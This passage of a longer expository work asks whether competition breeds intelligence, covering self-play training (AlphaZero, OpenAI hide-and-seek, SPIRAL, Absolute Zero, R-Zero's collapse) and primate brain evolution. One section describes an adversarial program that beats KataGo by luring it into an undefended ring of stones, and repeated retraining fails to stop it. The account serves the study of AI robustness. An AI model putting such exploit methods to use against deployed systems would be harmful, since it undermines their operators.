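When Proto and colleagues mixed more and less intelligent players, both kinds cooperated more and their earnings converged. They estimate that a player of any given intelligence earned about 3 units less per round in a low-scoring group than in a mixed one. Players in this game benefited from having more intelligent partners, whereas a chess player scores worse against more intelligent opponents.

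In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2024) found that telling players about each other's intelligence reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because more intelligent players placed less trust in partners they knew were less intelligent. As with Anna's car, having more information left people worse off because it changed how they treated each other.

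### When strategic depth pays

Calculating further ahead is safest in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, because an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least the value of the game, even against an opponent who plays badly. If only two people play the guessing game, the lower number always wins, so 0 can't lose. That guarantee no longer holds with three or more players, and a player who thinks further ahead than the others also has to know how far they will think.

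That knowledge can be worth more than any number of extra steps of reasoning. Suppose the other investors in the rising share are equally likely to sell on day 10, 20 or 30. An investor who doesn't know which day it will be does best by selling on day 19, and makes $12.67 on average. One who finds out the date can sell the day before, and makes $19 on average, or $6.33 more. No amount of reasoning about what perfectly rational investors would do could reveal the date, but a good understanding of these particular investors might.

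An understanding of the other party has to stay useful long enough to repay its cost. If a seller spends $500 studying a customer's preferences, and this adds $20 to the profit on each later deal, the study pays for itself after 25 deals. If the customer's preferences change before then, the seller loses money. If the deals never change, a competitor can copy the successful offer without studying the customer.

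Finally, it may matter whether others know how much a player understands. If the other investors learn that someone knows the date, they may sell as soon as she does, and the price may fall before she has sold all her shares. She would do better to sell quietly, or through a broker nobody is watching.

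## Whether opponents keep supplying harder problems: self-play and league training

When AI models have solved every problem in a mathematics test, somebody has to write a harder one. In chess, nobody has to do this, because the game gets harder as the opponent improves. AI developers use this in *self-play*, where a system trains by competing against copies or earlier versions of itself. If self-play could go on indefinitely, competition would produce more intelligent systems as well as reward them.

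### How AlphaZero trains against itself

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaZero learned to play chess, starting with random moves and no knowledge of the game except its rules.

Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability p for each legal move, which serves as a first guess at what to play. It also outputs a number v that predicts the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win.

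AlphaZero then searches by trying out many sequences of moves for both sides, favouring moves the network rates highly and moves it has seldom tried in the search. The share of the search spent on each move gives that move a new probability, π. This is usually a better guide than p because it takes into account where the moves lead.

AlphaZero chooses the moves for both sides in this way until the game ends with a result z, which is 1, 0 or −1. It then adjusts the network to reduce

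(z − v)² − Σ π log p

plus a small penalty that keeps the network's internal numbers from growing too large. The first term is small if the network predicted the result well. The second is small if its first guess at the moves agreed with the search.

Suppose AlphaZero's network gives a position a value of 0.1 and a knight move a probability of 20%. The search spends 60% of its effort on that move, and AlphaZero plays it and wins. Training then pushes the value towards 1 and the probability towards 60%. The next search starts from better guesses, so it wastes less effort on bad moves and gives the network better moves to learn from.

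Silver and colleagues ran this loop separately for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), using 5,000 chips to play the games and 64 to train the networks.

| Game | Time to overtake an earlier program | Final match of 100 games |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 4 hours (Stockfish) | Won 28, drew 72, lost 0 against Stockfish |
| Shogi | Under 2 hours (Elmo) | Won 90, drew 2, lost 8 against Elmo |
| Go | 8 hours (AlphaGo Lee) | Won 60, lost 40 against AlphaGo Zero |

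In chess, AlphaZero searched about 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 70 million. AlphaZero made up for the smaller number by searching mainly the moves its network rated as promising.

### Why an equal opponent teaches more

A beginner who plays AlphaZero loses no matter what she tries, so she can't learn from the results which of her ideas were good. Against another beginner, a good idea sometimes turns a loss into a win.

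Under the Elo formula, and assuming no draws, a program testing a change that makes it ten rating points stronger needs about 4,800 games against an equal opponent to be reasonably sure (two standard errors) that the improvement isn't luck. Against an opponent 800 points stronger or weaker, it needs over 120,000, because the change affects so few results. In self-play the opponent improves at the same rate as the learner, so the learner always has the opponent it can learn from fastest.

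Evenly matched players do not always learn from playing each other, though. If Anna and Boris both play matching pennies by tossing their coins to choose a side, their chances are equal, but neither will learn anything from the results.

### Hide-and-seek

*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) describes someone alone at a Go board who tries to surround as much territory as possible with black stones. The best solution is to put stones all along the edge, and a player who finds it has nothing left to learn. If a second player puts down a white stone after each black one, the puzzle becomes Go, which has occupied people for thousands of years.

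Leibo and colleagues call the resulting series of challenges an *autocurriculum*. Each learner keeps changing the other's task, so nobody has to design the next one. The researchers hoped this would solve the "problem problem", their name for the labour of inventing ever more tasks for AI systems to learn from.

The best-known example is OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, described in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019). Up to three simulated hiders played against up to three seekers in a space with walls, boxes and two ramps. Both sides could move objects and lock them in place. At each moment, the hiders gained a point if no seeker could see any of them and lost a point otherwise, while the seekers got the opposite score. The seekers couldn't move at first, which gave the hiders time to prepare. Neither team got points for using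 the objects.

| Games played so far | New strategy |
|---|---|
| Start of training | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| About 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them |
| About 100 million | Seekers use ramps to climb into the shelters |
| About 110 million | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them there |
| About 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter |
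| Later | Hiders lock all the boxes they aren't using |

Baker and colleagues had expected no new strategies after the hiders locked the ramps. But the seekers exploited a quirk of the simulation that let them push themselves along while standing on a box they were holding.

Each new strategy gave the other team a reason to find a counter-strategy. But after the hiders learned to lock the ramps, the seekers took about 270 million more games to learn to ride on a box, and Baker and colleagues think the hide-and-seek environment probably allows no strategies beyond these six. When they varied the rooms and starting positions less, fewer strategies appeared.

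### When improvement goes round in circles

Self-play can also fail while there is still plenty to learn. Suppose a program plays rock-paper-scissors and each new version trains only to beat the previous one. The first version always plays rock, so the second plays paper, the third scissors and the fourth rock again. Each new version always beats the one before it, but after 300 versions the program is no better than it was at the start.

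Leibo and colleagues warn that forgetting can cause the same problem in larger games. Suppose a chess program learns to stop a certain attack, and its opponents give the attack up. If the program then forgets the defence, the old attack will work again. (Forgetting can also be harmless. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several standard sequences from human Go and later dropped some of them for others it preferred.)

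The usual remedy is to keep older versions as opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the first version plays rock and each new version learns to beat the whole collection of earlier ones. The second version plays paper, and so does the third, because paper beats the old rock player and draws with the old paper player. Scissors becomes worthwhile only when the collection contains enough paper. As the collection grows, it approaches equal shares of all three, and a player who picks a version from it at random each round becomes almost impossible to exploit, although the newest version on its own is still easy to beat.

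DeepMind trained AlphaStar, its program for the video game StarCraft II, with *league training*, which adds opponents whose job is to find weaknesses. Such an opponent can be useful even if it plays badly overall. Suppose it knows only one surprise attack, which any prepared player can stop. If the attack beats the main player, the main player has to learn to prepare for it, and the league can keep the attacker so that the main player doesn't forget how.

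There is reason to expect less of this circling among the strongest players of games like chess and Go. A perfect player never does worse than the value of the game, so nobody can beat her on average if the players take turns going first. She therefore can't be part of a circle in which each player beats the next. Such a circle can form only among players who make different mistakes, but superhuman programs still make mistakes, so they could form one.

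### How superhuman Go programs lose

KataGo, an open-source Go program that learned mainly by self-play, is much stronger than any human. Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program purely to beat it. The attacker gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups. The attacker then surrounds and captures the ring without KataGo detecting the danger.

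The attack could still beat KataGo even when KataGo's search visited positions ten million times per move, presumably because the search relied on the same network to evaluate those positions. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned to carry out the attack without a computer and won convincingly against several superhuman programs.

KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from the attack to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a retrained attacker still won 65% of games against the December 2023 version. The developers added positions from that attacker as well, but another retrained attacker won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo used 65,536 visits per move. The defences did seem to make the attack harder, since these win rates were lower than the original attacker's against an undefended KataGo.

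By the Elo formula, a player who wins 56% of games is about 40 rating points stronger than the opponent. But the attacker's rating would be a poor guide to its results against anyone else, because people can easily handle the positions it relies on. KataGo beats the best human players, the attacker beats KataGo, and people can beat the attacker, much as in rock-paper-scissors.

Self-play probably didn't expose KataGo's weakness because both copies shared it. If neither copy can threaten a ring of stones, neither learns to defend one. A different opponent can therefore supply problems that self-play would not, and KataGo still had something important to learn long after it surpassed human players. But training a program against known attacks may not be enough to make it safe, since two rounds of repairs didn't stop the next attacker.

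### Whether the skill carries over

None of this shows whether competition makes a player better at anything else. AlphaZero's training method worked for three games, but skill at one did not transfer to the others. *Learning to Play* (2026), on reinforcement learning and games, notes that a network trained for chess can't play Go well.

Baker and colleagues tested the hide-and-seek players on five new tasks with the same kinds of objects, against untrained players and players trained alone with a reward for seeking out unfamiliar situations. The hide-and-seek players did slightly better than both groups on three tasks, such as putting boxes on marked sites. They were slightly worse than the players trained alone at keeping count of hidden boxes. Although they had already built shelters in many millions of games, they learned to build one around a cylinder more slowly than untrained players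 and ended up no better at it.

Baker and colleagues suspect that the players' skills were too closely tied to hide-and-seek to be reused in other tasks. Language models might do better because they already use the same words and ways of reasoning for many tasks.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *SPIRAL* by having each language model play noughts and crosses, a very small form of poker and a simple negotiation game against itself. Training made the model more likely to repeat reasoning that led to wins and less likely to repeat reasoning that led to losses. They then gave it eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge that were not used in training. For comparison, they trained other copies to imitate 25,000 winning games by a larger model.

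| Model | Average score before | After imitating games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

The gains are surprisingly large for such simple games. Liu and colleagues think the models learned habits that are useful in mathematics too. Late in training, the model worked through the possible cases one by one in 72% of its games and 71% of its solutions to mathematics problems. It calculated average winnings in 78% of games, but used the same kind of calculation in only 28% of the mathematics. (Another language model did the classifying.)

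However, the three models that gained 8 points or more were base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. The other two gained 2.0 and 1.4 points. Self-play may have helped the base models partly by teaching them to reason properly before they answered, which the other two could already do. Some evidence for this is that, without a correction for the advantage of playing a particular side, the model stopped writing out its reasoning and its score in mathematics fell from 35% to 12%.

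Ordinary training can also produce much of the improvement in game play that self-play did. The base model won an average of 18.7% of its matches against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash across six games, three of them new to it. After self-play it won 59.5%, and an instruction-trained model that had not been through this self-play won 57.6%.

### Was it the competition?

Liu and colleagues compared self-play with training against opponents that never improved. Training against random moves failed. Training against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite helped, but less than self-play did, and its gains levelled off.

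This is better evidence for using a well-matched opponent than for using an adaptive one. Early in training, the model lost every game to Gemini, so it could learn little from the results. By the end, it was winning 62.5% of games. A series of fixed opponents, each slightly stronger than the last, might have worked as well as self-play.

The model's progress against itself also seems to have slowed. Liu and colleagues measured how often it beat the version from 16 training steps earlier.

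| Training step | Games won against the earlier version | Equivalent rating gain |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 52.3% | 16 |
| 128 | 51.7% | 12 |
| 384 | 50.9% | 6 |

The differences are small enough that chance could explain them, but Liu and colleagues also report that the gains began to level off in long runs. One would expect this in a game like noughts and crosses, where players who make no mistakes always draw. Training on more varied games may help. In *Stratagem* (2026), a later, similar project, training on several games gave the best results on six of nine tests.

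The most useful comparison would be to train the same model for just as long on ordinary problems, such as mathematics puzzles, always choosing ones that it solves about half the time. If it improved as much as it does against an opponent, the benefit would come from practice at the right difficulty, and the opponent would just be a convenient way to provide it.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) come closer to separating the two in *Absolute Zero*. In their system, one language model both sets and solves programming puzzles. It writes a short program and an input, and a computer runs the program to find the output. The model then has to work out the output, find an input that would produce it, or reconstruct a program from examples of its inputs and outputs.

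As solver, the model earns a reward for a correct answer. As setter, it earns

1 − r

where r is the share of attempts that succeed, but it earns nothing if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. A puzzle that the solver gets right once in eight attempts is therefore worth 0.875, and an impossible one is worth 0. The setter does best when the solver nearly always fails, so the two roles are partly rivals.

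The skill carried over from programming to mathematics. A model already specialised in code, with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network), gained 15.2 percentage points on mathematics tests. Comparable models trained on programming problems written or selected by people gained 0.65 points on average. Across programming and mathematics together, models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. The smallest model seemed to stop improving at puzzles like those it had trained on, while the other two were still getting better after 200 training steps.

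Zhao and colleagues then trained a model only as a solver, without rewarding it for setting good puzzles.

| Training of the 7-billion-parameter base model | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 39.8% |
| One kind of puzzle only | 43.3% |
| All three kinds, as solver only | 45.4% |
| All three kinds, as setter and solver | 46.8% |

Training the setter to find the solver's limits therefore accounted for only 1.4 of the 7 points gained, and using three kinds of puzzle instead of one made more difference. The comparison is imperfect because the same model still wrote the puzzles and may have got better at writing them as it learned to solve them. But it suggests that most of the improvement came from practising on varied puzzles with reliable answers, and that training the setter against the solver added a little.

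Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) go further in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* by using a model that has never learned from human writing. One part of their system searches through possible computer programs for ones that produce useful training data, and a model learns to predict the programs' output. The more computing they used, the better the model predicted several kinds of real data it had never seen, and the improvement followed a regular trend. Habits learned from human writing can't explain this improvement, though they might explain the results of the other experiments. But they describe the work as an early proof of concept, and predicting data slightly better is a much smaller achievement than designing a bridge.

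### When the questions stop making sense

In chess, the rules determine who has won, and Zhao and colleagues could run each program to find the right answer. R-Zero, another system in which language models set and solve problems, has no such check. It trains one copy of a model to ask mathematics questions and another to answer them, and treats the second copy's most common answer as correct.

In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed R-Zero for ten rounds of training. The model's average score on seven mathematics tests rose from 46.2% to 49.1% by the third round, then fell to 34.6% by the tenth.

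They found that many of the questions had become meaningless, for example because they contradicted themselves or left out a necessary condition. The share of sampled questions that made sense fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. To select questions of medium difficulty, R-Zero keeps those on which the solver's answers partly disagree. But the answers to a meaningless question often disagree too, so the selection raised the share of meaningless questions, and only 28% of those it kept were valid.

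To check that the invalid questions were doing harm, Li and colleagues trained one model on a set of 1,273 questions, 507 of them invalid, and another on the same set after a stronger model had repaired the invalid ones. The model trained on the repaired set averaged 49.9%, compared with 46.5% for the other.

The questions also became repetitive. In the fifth round, three types made up nearly 60% of a sample. R-Zero penalises repetition but detects it by similar wording, so a questioner can avoid the penalty by rewording the same question. A questioner and solver can therefore cycle without making progress, much as players do in rock-paper-scissors.

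Other systems of this kind have often stalled or declined. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026), R-Zero did best in the fourth of 15 rounds. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) reports that a model trained on questions about images peaked by the sixth round, while the share of questions with correct answers fell from 68.5% to 43.6%. *Dr. Zero* (2026), on models that learn to search for information, found little or no improvement after the first few rounds. The model in *MM-Zero* (2026) was still improving in the fifth round, but some of the other systems also improved for that long before they declined.

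Training can break down even when a computer checks the answers. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) used programming puzzles with definite answers and found that training broke down permanently if nothing filtered the puzzles before the model learned from them, however the rewards were designed.

Li and colleagues kept their own version improving for ten rounds, after which it scored 5.75 points above the original model. They rewarded the questioner only for questions that made sense and differed from the others in more than their wording. But first they had to teach the solver to recognise bad questions, using examples labelled by a much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Chess doesn't require this help, because the rules determine which moves are legal regardless of what the players know.

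## Whether social rivalry enlarged primate brains

In self-play, rivals can make each other more capable by setting each other harder problems. Some psychologists and biologists think something similar happened in evolution, and that monkeys, apes and people have large brains mainly because their ancestors had to deal with one another. If so, natural selection kept favoring better thinking after it had stopped helping in the search for food. Other researchers think the need to find food was the main reason.

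### Why apes might need to be clever

Humphrey (1976), in *The social function of intellect*, asked why great apes do so well on psychologists' reasoning tests when they seem to need so little reasoning in the wild. During two months in the Virunga mountains, he saw gorillas do little but eat, sleep and play. Chimpanzees fish for termites with sticks, but they learn how by trial and error or by copying others, and an animal that can copy a good technique has less need to invent one. Humphrey concluded that extra intellect fairly soon stops helping with practical problems, just as even Einstein could not have scored more than 100% in a school exam.

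Other members of the group pose harder problems because they react. Humphrey compared dealing with them to chess, in which each player has to consider how the other might answer. An animal's rivals also belong to its own breeding population, so if cleverer animals leave more offspring, the next generation will face cleverer rivals. Humphrey called this a "ratchet" and expected it to stop mainly because social arguments would leave too little time for gathering food.

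The psychologists Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten developed this into the *Machiavellian intelligence* hypothesis, in which primates compete with members of their own group for food and mates. The main evidence is that primates deceive each other more often in species with a relatively large neocortex, the part of the brain most involved in learning and processing information. But Dunbar and Shultz, in *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* (2017), ask why animals would live in close-knit groups if all they got from it was exploitation.

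Robin Dunbar's version, the *social brain* hypothesis, puts more weight on keeping track of relationships. A group of 10 animals contains 45 pairs and a group of 50 contains 1,225, so an ape that wants to know who will support whom in a fight has far more to learn in the larger group.

None of this explains why human brains grew so much more than those of other apes, whose groups were probably about as large. Flinn, Geary and Ward (2005), in *Ecological dominance, social competition, and coalitionary arms races*, adopt the biologist Richard Alexander's answer. He thought our ancestors became so good at coping with predators, weather and hunger that other people became their "principal hostile force of nature". From then on, people who could predict and outmanoeuvre their neighbours had the most surviving children.

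Flinn and colleagues think this rivalry was largely between coalitions, and that it met fewer obstacles than other evolutionary arms races. A male guppy with a brighter tail, for example, attracts more females but also more predators, whereas people who got better at organising against their neighbours probably got better at finding food as well. Because success depended on relative ability, better thinking stayed useful however clever everyone already was.

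### Deception, alliances and cooperation

Suppose an ape finds a tree with ripe fruit. She can deceive others by keeping quiet and eating alone. She can form an alliance by bringing a friend to help her drive off a stronger rival. Or she can cooperate by sharing the fruit with a neighbour who will share the next find with her.

Deception, alliances and sharing all take some intelligence, but the benefits of being clever differ. Deception moves fruit from one ape to another, and it gets harder as the others get cleverer. An alliance benefits its members but leaves an outsider worse off. Sharing can leave both apes better fed, because neither goes hungry on a day when she finds nothing. It also gets easier if the neighbour is clever enough to remember who shared last time, much as people in the repeated prisoner's dilemma earned more with intelligent partners.

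The primatologist Frans de Waal disliked calling his chimpanzees Machiavellian because the word leaves out the intelligence that peacemaking takes. In a passage quoted in The Montreal Review's *Machiavellian intelligence in primates and Machiavelli*, he gives the example of a male who waits for the right moment to make peace with a rival. Cooperation and rivalry may also be connected, as McNally and Jackson (2013) argue in *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception*. Where apes share food, for example, a cheat can gain by pretending to have found none.

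### How an arms race starts and stops in a model

In *The dynamics of Machiavellian intelligence* (2006), Gavrilets and Vose built a mathematical model to test whether social rivalry could enlarge brains. They simulated groups of 50 to 150 individuals in which males learned social tricks from one another and used them to compete for mates.

Genes control two traits. Learning ability, a, runs from 0 to 1 and determines how quickly a male picks up tricks. Cerebral capacity, c, is the number of tricks his brain can hold, up to a maximum that Gavrilets and Vose set at 16, 32 or 64. Both traits have a cost, because a large brain uses a lot of energy and makes birth more dangerous. (The human brain is about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy at rest.) A child survives to adulthood with probability

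v = exp(−½ [(a/2)² + (c/2c_max)²])

where c_max is the maximum capacity. A child with neither trait always survives, while one with the highest possible level of both survives 78% of the time. Daughters inherit the same genes and bear the same cost, although only males use the tricks.

Each trick has a value between 0 and 1, and a male's social skill, m, is the total value of the tricks he knows. When two males compete, the first wins with probability

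P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(m₁ − m₂)/2))

This is the Elo formula on a different scale. A male who knows one more trick of average value than everyone else is rated about 43 points higher and wins 56% of his contests. Tricks that both males know cancel out, so a trick gives no advantage once everyone has learned it.

In the model, winning slightly more contests can bring a male many more matings, because the most successful males get a disproportionate share, much as superstars do of earnings. The table gives matings as a multiple of those of a male who wins half his contests. The last two columns give the averages the simulated groups reached with a maximum capacity of 64.

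| Matings of a male who wins every contest | Matings of a male with one extra trick | Learning ability reached | Capacity reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.3 | 0.30 | 47.5 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.33 | 54.5 |
| 20 | 1.7 | 0.36 | 57.0 |

At first, neither learning ability nor room for tricks increases for thousands of generations. Learning quickly puts a male at a disadvantage if he has no room for tricks, and so does having room for tricks he can't learn. Both traits start to increase when a gene for one happens to survive until a mutation for the other appears, which typically took 5,000 to 25,000 generations in the simulations. After that, every further mutation lets its bearer learn more tricks and win more contests, and both traits reached substantial levels within another 5,000 to 10,000 generations. In humans, with about 25 years to a generation, this second stage would take 125,000 to 250,000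 years.

Learning ability stops rising when the extra early deaths from a further increase would cancel out the extra matings. Capacity rises close to the maximum that Gavrilets and Vose allowed, so the model doesn't show where it would have stopped without that limit. With the values in the middle row, the formula for survival implies that about one child in ten dies because of its brain.

During the arms race, the males built up bigger collections of tricks, but the tricks became simpler. Complex tricks tended to be more valuable, but simple ones spread faster from one male to another.

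The model shows only that rivalry could have enlarged brains. Gavrilets and Vose say that the model doesn't explain why this happened only in the human line, and warn against applying it directly to human history. Skills that aren't competitive, such as making stone tools, might have the same effect. According to *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains*, any skill could do so if it is hard to learn, passes from one individual to another and helps its owner have children.

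### Group size, fruit and brain size

If social life enlarged primate brains, as the social brain hypothesis holds, species with more complicated social lives should have larger brains. In 1992 Dunbar found that primates in larger groups have a higher *neocortex ratio*, the size of the neocortex divided by the size of the rest of the brain. He found no such link with the amount of fruit they ate. In *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*, the anthropologist Alex DeCasien describes two other studies that contradicted each other. One found the largest brains in monogamous species and the other in species where both sexes have several mates, yet both were presented as support for the hypothesis.

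In *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality* (2017), DeCasien and colleagues compared more than 140 primate species. Older studies had used at most 43, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *What really made primate brains so big*. DeCasien's team reported that fruit-eaters have larger brains than leaf-eaters of similar body size, and that neither group size nor mating system explained the differences in brain size between species.

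They also allowed for how closely the species are related. If ten monkey species inherited both their large brains and their habit of living in large groups from the same ancestor, they provide little more evidence than a single species would. Counting them as ten independent cases would overstate the strength of the evidence.

Eating fruit could be linked to larger brains for two reasons. Ripe fruit appears in different places at different times and often has a tough skin, so finding and eating it may take more thought than eating leaves. But fruit also provides more energy, which could feed a brain that had grown for some other reason, such as rivalry. A link between diet and brain size therefore doesn't show that larger brains evolved because they helped primates find food.

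The results also depend on whose measurements researchers use. Powell, Isler and Barton (2017), in *Re-evaluating the link between brain size and behavioural ecology in primates*, linked brain size to diet, how large an area an animal ranges over and when it is active during the day or night. Like DeCasien and colleagues, they found little evidence that group size matters. But their results changed when they switched datasets, even when both covered the same species and variables. They doubt that such correlations can reveal why brains grew.

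Later studies gave some support to both sides. *Why big brains?* (2021) linked brain size to two measures of social life, though all of its best models for primates included diet. In *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution* (2022), Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues concluded that both factors influenced how brain size evolved.

Researchers disagree partly because they measure brain size in different ways. Shultz and Dunbar (2022), in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, reviewed 44 earlier analyses. Social life was consistently linked to the absolute size of the brain and neocortex, and diet to the size of the brain relative to the body. A monkey with a 100-gram brain and a 10-kilogram body has a smaller brain in absolute terms than one with a 150-gram brain and a 30-kilogram body, but a larger brain relative to its body. Researchers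 have not settled which measure matters more for thinking. Shultz and Dunbar's analysis also suggests that neocortex size predicts group size, so large brains may have made large groups possible.

Dunbar's *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* (2026) examines the order in which primates evolved larger bodies and brains. Bodies seem to have grown first. Brains followed, and in monkeys and apes they kept growing until they were unusually large for the animals' body size. Dunbar suggests that primates formed larger groups for protection from predators, but that their brains could grow only once they ate more fruit. If social life supplied the reason for larger brains and diet supplied the energy, one would expect brain size to correlate with both.

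The pattern is weaker outside the primates. Researchers once reported that social carnivores have relatively large brains, but the trend disappeared when other researchers left out the dog family. Bears and members of the weasel family mostly live alone, yet their brains are fairly large for their bodies. *Multiple Determinants of Whole and Regional Brain Volume among Terrestrial Carnivorans* found no link between social life and overall brain size, although more social species had a relatively larger cerebrum, the part that includes the neocortex.

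### Brains on an energy budget

The human brain has tripled in size since the australopithecines, early relatives who lived millions of years ago. Correlations between living species can't show what caused brains to grow, so González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, turned each hypothesis into a mathematical model. They then calculated how large a brain and body each would produce, given the energy needed to grow and maintain brain tissue.

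The best match to humans was a mixture of 60% ecological challenges, 30% cooperative ones and 10% competition between groups, ZME Science reports. The mixture included no competition between individuals, the force that drives Gavrilets and Vose's model. Despite its 30% share, cooperation was linked to smaller brains, according to *How human brains became so big* (2018), probably because individuals could save energy by relying on what others provided.

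González-Forero had expected arms races to matter, but in a passage quoted in *Why did We Evolve such Big Brains?* (2018), he says they failed to produce stable brains of human size. A comparison with the lobbying companies suggests one possible reason. If every individual grows a larger brain to beat the others, nobody wins more often, and everybody has less energy left for growth and children. Rivals who can get more food by thinking better don't have this problem, because the extra food helps meet the larger brain's energy needs.

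A good explanation of the size of the adult human brain should also account for the timing of children's growth. Their brains grow early and their bodies late, which keeps them small, vulnerable and unproductive for longer than other apes (McElreath, 2018, *Sizing up human brain evolution*).

Many animals live in difficult environments but have not evolved human-sized brains. González-Forero thinks the difference was culture, since people who learn skills from others don't have to work everything out for themselves. His conclusion is less opposed to the social hypotheses than it first appears, because learning from others is also social, though it is not a form of rivalry.

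The two models make different assumptions about what a large brain is good for. Gavrilets and Vose assume that the cleverest males get many more matings, and leave out any benefit in finding food. González-Forero and Gardner include the energy a brain can help an animal obtain. To decide between the models, researchers would need to know how much a slightly cleverer ancestor gained from outwitting rivals and how much from finding food.

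### Yudkowsky's argument from human evolution

The same question affects one of the main arguments for an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky sees no sign in the fossil record that better thinking became harder and harder to evolve. Our ancestors took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and 1.8 million from there to modern humans. If each improvement had taken ten times as long as the one before, their progress would soon have stopped. Yudkowsky admits that choosing three kinds of fossil proves little, but he thinks that brain sizes, tools and campfires also show steady or slightly accelerating progress.

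He also argues from the brain's energy use. Suppose a mutation lets a brain do the same thinking with 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%. If the animal can already outwit any deer and gains nothing from further thought, selection should shrink the brain and free the energy for other uses. But human brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so additional thinking must have been worth the energy.

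Finally, Yudkowsky uses a result from population genetics. If a mutation gives its bearers a fraction s more offspring than average, it has a chance of about 2s of spreading through the whole population. If it does spread, it takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations, where N is the population size. The table assumes 500,000 individuals.

| Advantage (s) | Chance of spreading | Generations needed |
|---|---|---|
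| 3% | 6% | 875 |
| 0.3% | 0.6% | 8,700 |
| 0.03% | 0.06% | 87,000 |

At 25 years a generation, a mutation with an advantage of 0.03% would need over two million years to spread through a population. Since our ancestors' brains changed greatly in about that time, many of the mutations responsible must have given a much larger advantage.

But s measures extra offspring, not better thinking. It depends both on how much a mutation improves thinking, g, and on how many extra offspring each unit of improvement brings, w:

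s = w × g

Suppose an early mutation makes its bearers 1% better at solving problems, and each percentage point of improvement leads to 1% more offspring. A later mutation makes its bearers only 0.1% better, but by then each percentage point leads to 10% more offspring. Both mutations give a 1% advantage in offspring, so they are equally likely to spread and take equally long to do so. The fossil record would show no slowdown, even though the later mutation improved problem-solving only a tenth as much.

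Yudkowsky concedes a similar point, saying that "inflated fitness advantages" occur in runaway sexual selection, where everyone tries to mate with whoever seems even slightly cleverer. To the extent that this happened, human evolution is a poorer guide to how much an AI would gain from greater intelligence on a problem such as predicting how a protein folds, where being slightly better brings no outsized reward. His reasoning applies to any contest that rewards rank, though he mentions only mate choice. In Gavrilets and Vose's model, for example, one extra trick brings 31% more matings when the best males get five times the usual number, and 66% more when they get 20 times.

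However, rivalry hides falling returns only if it increasingly inflates the value of better thinking over time. If rivalry had always made small improvements ten times as valuable, it would have helped early and late mutations equally, and evolution would still have slowed as the gains in thinking shrank. Alexander's hypothesis implies that rivalry did have a growing effect, because rivals became more important as people mastered their surroundings. If he was right, the fossil record is weak evidence about whether better thinking was getting harder to achieve. Yudkowsky's argument is stronger if food was the main reason for larger brains, as González-Forero and Gardner found.

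Even then, inflation is possible, because the search for food can also reward doing better than others. If a drought kills the half of a group that finds the least food, an ape who finds 1% more than the average survives and one who finds 1% less dies. A small difference in ability then has a large effect on survival, even though no ape has outwitted another.

Yudkowsky also argues that if returns had fallen, other species should have nearly caught up with humans, just as many species are poisonous and none is far ahead of the rest. But a single species could also have pulled ahead by luck. In Gavrilets and Vose's model, growth took off only after a long wait, and the length of that wait varied greatly between simulations by chance alone. A species in which growth had started would be far ahead of one still waiting, even if each further step was getting harder.

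Gavrilets and Vose note that human brains stopped growing, or even shrank slightly, in the last 35,000 to 50,000 years. Yudkowsky accepts that the benefits of further thinking, or of larger brains, may have levelled off by then. Difficult births may also have limited the size of babies' heads, but Yudkowsky doubts this limit was very strict, partly because Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans.

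### From outwitting rivals to understanding nature

Rivalry may have inflated the value of small improvements in intelligence, but the intelligence that evolved also works on problems posed by nature. Yudkowsky describes human brains as mostly adapted to modelling and outwitting other people, and finds it remarkable that they can invent computer science. Skills that evolved in a contest can therefore carry over to fixed problems, although OpenAI's simulated players learned little from hide-and-seek that was useful elsewhere.

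Social skills may not carry over perfectly to problems posed by nature. Humphrey thought people tend to treat nature as though it would bargain with them. A gambler who keeps betting on red after losing behaves as though the roulette wheel will eventually give in. Humphrey also thought this habit could help by accident. A farmer who treats crops like a partner and responds to how they grow may get a better harvest.

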